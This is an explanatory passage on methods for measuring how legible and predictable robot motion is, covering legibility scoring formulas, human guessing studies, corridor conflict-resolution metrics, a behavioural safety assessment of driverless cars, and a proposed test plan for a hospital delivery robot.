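Uncertainty here is entropy, which is highest when all the goals seem equally likely. With two goals, an observer who is 90% sure of one gives a clarity of 0.53. Being 90% sure of the wrong goal gives the same result, so a car that misleads everyone can score as well as one that informs them. Clarity also depends on the list of goals. With four goals and the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other three, the same 90% gives 0.69. Shinde and colleagues therefore want engineers to declare the list for each type of situation and keep it fixed.

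All these scores measure how well a motion fits the model. If the model is wrong about people, a high score is no evidence that anyone will understand the robot.

### Ten legibility scores on the same motions

Researchers who invent a legibility planner usually compare its best path with a path from one other method, ask people to guess the goal, and recommend the planner that did better. Comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments, and each might test only one or two paths. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) used a method that required less work in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They made a fixed set of motions by hand, asked people about each, and checked how well ten scoring formulas from six papers agreed with the answers.

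Researchers filmed a robot arm making eight different reaches toward one of three coloured objects, with one reach made deliberately confusing. They recruited 640 people online and showed each reach to about 80 of them. Each person saw the first quarter of the reach, then the first half, the first three quarters and the whole reach, and guessed the object each time. The researchers used the share of correct guesses as the true legibility of each clip.

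Most of the formulas' scores had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with people's guesses, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The best formula uses people's own guesses as an input, so its success is unsurprising, and computing it takes at least as much effort as asking people. Of the other formulas, Wallkotter and colleagues preferred one that measures how directly the robot's hand is moving toward the object. They used the formulas' published settings, and some formulas would probably have done better with tuning.

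Several formulas designed for reinforcement learning were negatively correlated with people's guesses. These formulas subtract points for a long path to keep the robot efficient. But a clip that shows more of the reach also shows a longer path, so the penalty lowered the scores of clips whose goals were easier to guess. The differences in how much the clips showed may also have inflated the other formulas' correlations. A formula that only measured how much of the reach people had seen would presumably have correlated with their guesses too.

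In a second test with a simulated arm and four cubes, 102 people saw the first half of two reaches from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed right, but most of the formulas give a motion the same score from every angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula rated the straight reach as more legible, but people disagreed. Six clips provide little evidence about which formula is best in general, but the results suggest that engineers should use such scores to discard bad paths and then ask people about the rest.

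### What people say

To measure predictability, researchers tell people the robot's goal and ask how they expect it to move. Dragan and Srinivasa had people draw the path they expected before they saw the robot move. The order matters because people who see a helpful motion first may decide that they had expected it all along, as the tea makers seem to have done. A drawing shows where the hand should go, but not how fast it should move or what the elbow should do. A sudden burst of speed along the expected path would therefore go undetected.

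Researchers can measure legibility by letting people stop a video as soon as they think they know the robot's goal, or by cutting the video at a fixed point and asking for a guess. The first method measures how long people take to answer, but cautious people wait until they are surer, which makes the robot look less legible. In the second, everyone judges the same motion, but the result doesn't show when someone would have been ready to act. Viewers who see longer and longer clips, as they did in Wallkotter and colleagues' study, may also stick to an early guess.

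Some experiments combine speed and correctness in one score, which can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points at the start of the video, falling steadily to 0 at the end, and a wrong answer always earns 0. With two objects to choose between, someone who guesses immediately averages 5 points, while someone who waits until 60% of the video has passed and is always right gets 4. Researchers can tell these two people apart by reporting answer times and the share of right answers separately.

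Researchers should also ask viewers how sure they are. If four viewers out of ten are wrong, it matters whether they are unsure or certain, because the certain ones will act on their mistake. Viewers' confidence also revealed which paths were overexaggerated in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments. Viewers also need to be able to answer "something else" or "I can't tell". Without those options, a viewer who thinks the robot has broken down has to name an object anyway, and will be right half the time when there are two.

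### What people do

In shared work, the most direct measure is coordination time, which is how long a person takes to infer the robot's goal and act on it. Researchers can't see the inference itself, so they need a task in which the person's actions reveal it, such as fetching the ingredients that go with the cup the robot is reaching for. A person who understands the robot will still look slow if both hands are full. Guessing can also distort the measure, because a person who always starts on the same one of two orders will look very quick about half the time, so researchers have to count wrong starts too.

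Evaluators can count how many times a supervisor intervenes per hundred robot motions. A low count may just mean that nobody is watching, so it helps to count separately the good reaches that the supervisor interrupts and the bad ones that the supervisor misses.

In a corridor, nobody presses a button or picks up a cup, so Goyal and colleagues worked out from the recorded paths when each encounter was settled. Their calculation starts with the predicted clearance, which is how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. Then

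conflict-resolution time = time of closest approach − time from which the predicted clearance stays comfortable

They counted a clearance of 0.8 metres, measured between the centres of the two, as comfortable. Suppose the predicted clearance reaches 0.9 metres at 2.5 seconds before the closest approach, drops to 0.6 when both step the same way, and then stays above 0.8 from 1.5 seconds before the closest approach. The conflict-resolution time is 1.5 seconds, because the clearance fell below 0.8 metres after first exceeding it. The 0.8-metre threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the ranking of the controllers stayed the same for any value from 0.6 to 1.0.

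The robot's share of the avoidance takes more steps. Goyal and colleagues define the conflict at each moment as

conflict = 1 − (predicted clearance / combined radius of robot and person)

and set it to zero when the clearance is larger than that radius. At every step they ask how much the conflict changed because the robot altered its velocity, compared with keeping the old one, and ask the same about the person. The robot's share is its part of the total reduction. If the robot's changes reduce the conflict by 0.25 and the person's by 0.50, the robot has done a third of the avoiding.

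This share can overrate a robot that steers into someone's path and then out again, because the robot gets credit for resolving a conflict it caused. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) proposed a second measure, engagement, for how much each party's actions make a conflict worse, and tried both measures in simulated encounters between pairs, groups and crowds. Neither measures legibility, because a robot that leaps aside at the last moment does most of the avoiding but gives people no advance sign of what it will do. Conflict-resolution time can also be long because a person is afraid of the robot and gives it plenty of room from the start.

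### Why ratings and behaviour disagree

To give a useful rating, people have to notice what the robot did, remember it and relate it to the question. Any of these steps can fail even when people walk more smoothly. In the corridor experiments, for example, each rating had to cover six passes. The distracted group's ratings of competence and discomfort also varied less than the other group's, as if many people had decided that the robot was fine. Pagliarani and colleagues also cite evidence that errors near the end of an interaction affect trust particularly strongly, so two robots that make the same number of errors may get different ratings.

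Behavioural measures can also miss things. Goyal and colleagues also measured how much unnecessary turning people did per metre walked, and found no significant differences between the controllers, perhaps because a narrow corridor leaves little room for turning. People can also coordinate smoothly with a robot they dislike or fear, and researchers can learn this only by asking them. When behaviour and ratings disagree, behaviour is the better evidence of whether people could anticipate the robot, and ratings of whether they would want to meet it again.

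### Comparing a car with human drivers

Engineers can't ask everyone on the street what they expect from a driverless car, but they can estimate it from large recordings of how people drive. Shinde and colleagues suggest building a model of what a vehicle would normally do next in a given situation, usually over the next three to five seconds in a city. Suppose a car starts to slow at a green light. Engineers use the model to generate 1,000 ways the drive could have continued from that moment, and count those at least as improbable as what the car did. If there are only 12, the car's conformity is 0.012, and someone should explain why it slowed. Because conformity is a share, it doesn't depend on units the way the raw log-probability does, but results from different models still can't be compared.

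The comparison has to take the situation into account. If human drivers brake hard at one junction in a thousand, nearly always for a reason, a car that brakes hard equally often but at random will match their overall figures and still surprise the people behind it. Shinde and colleagues' separate count of unexplained sudden movements would reveal such braking. For lane changes, they also measure how long the indicator was on before the car began to move sideways, and count the times when signal and motion disagreed.

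Even a good model of human driving doesn't capture what people expect from a particular car. Someone who has learned that robotaxis always wait may be surprised by one that takes its turn as promptly as a human driver. Recordings of human traffic can't show such expectations. Shinde and colleagues accept an observer model as a provisional substitute for tests with people if the manufacturer states the remaining uncertainty.

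### The behavioural safety assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that outside testers should examine how automated vehicles behave in traffic, without needing access to their software. It counts not creating hazards for others as part of safe behaviour. For example, if a car brakes hard to avoid one collision, the testers should consider whether the driver behind could run into it. This assessment comes closer to measuring predictability than most vehicle tests, which check whether particular parts work.

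The assessment has two parts. The first resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. In the second, the vehicle drives through simulated traffic in which other drivers make dangerous moves much more often than in reality, so the testers don't have to simulate the enormous distances over which such moves would come up naturally. The testers then correct the crash rate. If they made a certain move 100 times as common, they count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash.

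In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they tried this on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. They ran 783 cases three times each, and a single collision was enough to fail a skill. The software passed six of the 14. In the simulated traffic, it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. The researchers had told the software exactly where everything around it was, so the crashes came from poor decisions and not from poor sensing. (It may well be behind commercial systems. A Tesla passed all ten cases that they tried on a real track.)

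These results mostly concern collisions, but some bear on predictability. At a crosswalk, the software passed because it never hit the pedestrian. In 140 of the 150 runs, though, it waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, which the researchers classify as conservative or ultra-conservative. A driver behind might well wonder why it was still waiting. On another occasion, it stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red one, a reason nobody behind it could have guessed.

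On a roundabout, the software kept its right of way and reacted to merging vehicles only once they were in its path. It was arguably easy to anticipate because it was following a rule that drivers know, but it still collided 46% of the time in the fixed cases for this skill.

Liu and colleagues sort the collision-free runs into five classes, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Some of the boundaries come from traffic rules and studies of human road users, and others are engineering choices. A run in an extreme class is probably unusual, but the researchers didn't measure whether it surprised anyone, and a run in the normal class may still leave a pedestrian unsure what the car will do until the last second. The simulated drivers can't replace people in measuring this, because their behaviour comes from data on human traffic and they may not hesitate in front of a robotaxi as real drivers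 do. The researchers could easily show people recordings of the runs from the pedestrian's or following driver's position, stop each one just before the car acts, and ask what it will do next.

### Testing a hospital delivery robot

A company that has built a robot to carry supplies through hospital corridors and hand them to nurses should test the new controller against the same robot with its legibility term switched off, under the same speed limits and safety rules. It should also write down in advance which results would count as a failure. The safety system must be on during the test. *But Where Are You Going?* points out that an emergency stop overrides the motion the designers planned, so a robot that is easy to read in a demonstration may keep stopping abruptly in daily use.

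The participants should never have worked with the robot or helped to design it. Some should be nurses, who know what it is for and will take things from its arm. Others should be bystanders, such as visitors and patients, who have heard nothing about it, including people who use walking frames and wheelchairs. Nurses should say which item the robot is about to hand over, and visitors should say which side it will pass on.

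The first session can use videos filmed from where these people would stand or sit. The company cuts each video at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the motion, shows each person only one of the three cuts, and asks them to make a guess and say how sure they are. This is cheap, and it lets the company drop motions that nobody understands before anyone has to stand in front of the machine.

Then people meet the real robot in a corridor, once while paying attention and once while distracted. The distraction should occupy their eyes as well as their ears, for instance reading and answering messages. The company should record the conflict-resolution time, changes in walking speed and what the robot does. In the corridor experiments, the robot moved more abruptly when people were distracted, with an average acceleration of 1.70 metres per second squared instead of 1.34, which measurements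 of the people alone would not have shown. People rate the robot last, so that the questions don't influence what they look for.

Rare events need a separate test, because an ordinary session will probably contain none. The company should cover a camera, block the corridor, have an actor twice step to the same side as the robot, and take away the item the robot is reaching for. Failures that the company can't stage require many runs. To be 95% confident that the robot lunges less than once in 1,000 runs, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a lunge. Most of these runs can take place at night in an empty corridor or in simulation, as long as the company shows people the strangest ones afterwards and reports them individually.

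The same people should come back after a week and again after two or three months. Pagliarani and colleagues note that novelty effects fade over weeks, and that confidence can grow through uneventful use while the hardware wears out. They consider excessive trust after many routine handovers the most important case, and a single session can't reveal it. On the last visit, the robot could offer a wrong but harmless item to see who notices. The company should also ask people how often they think the robot succeeds, and report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the average error would be zero if half the nurses guessed 20 percentage points too high and half guessed 20 points too low.

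After any update that changes how the robot moves, the company should repeat the video test and a short corridor test with two groups: people who know the old motion and people who have never seen the robot. If the newcomers do well and the experienced people do badly, the new motion is clear but conflicts with what people learned to expect from the old one, and the staff need a demonstration before they meet the robot in the corridor. If both groups do badly, the company should go back to the old motion, unless the update fixed something dangerous.
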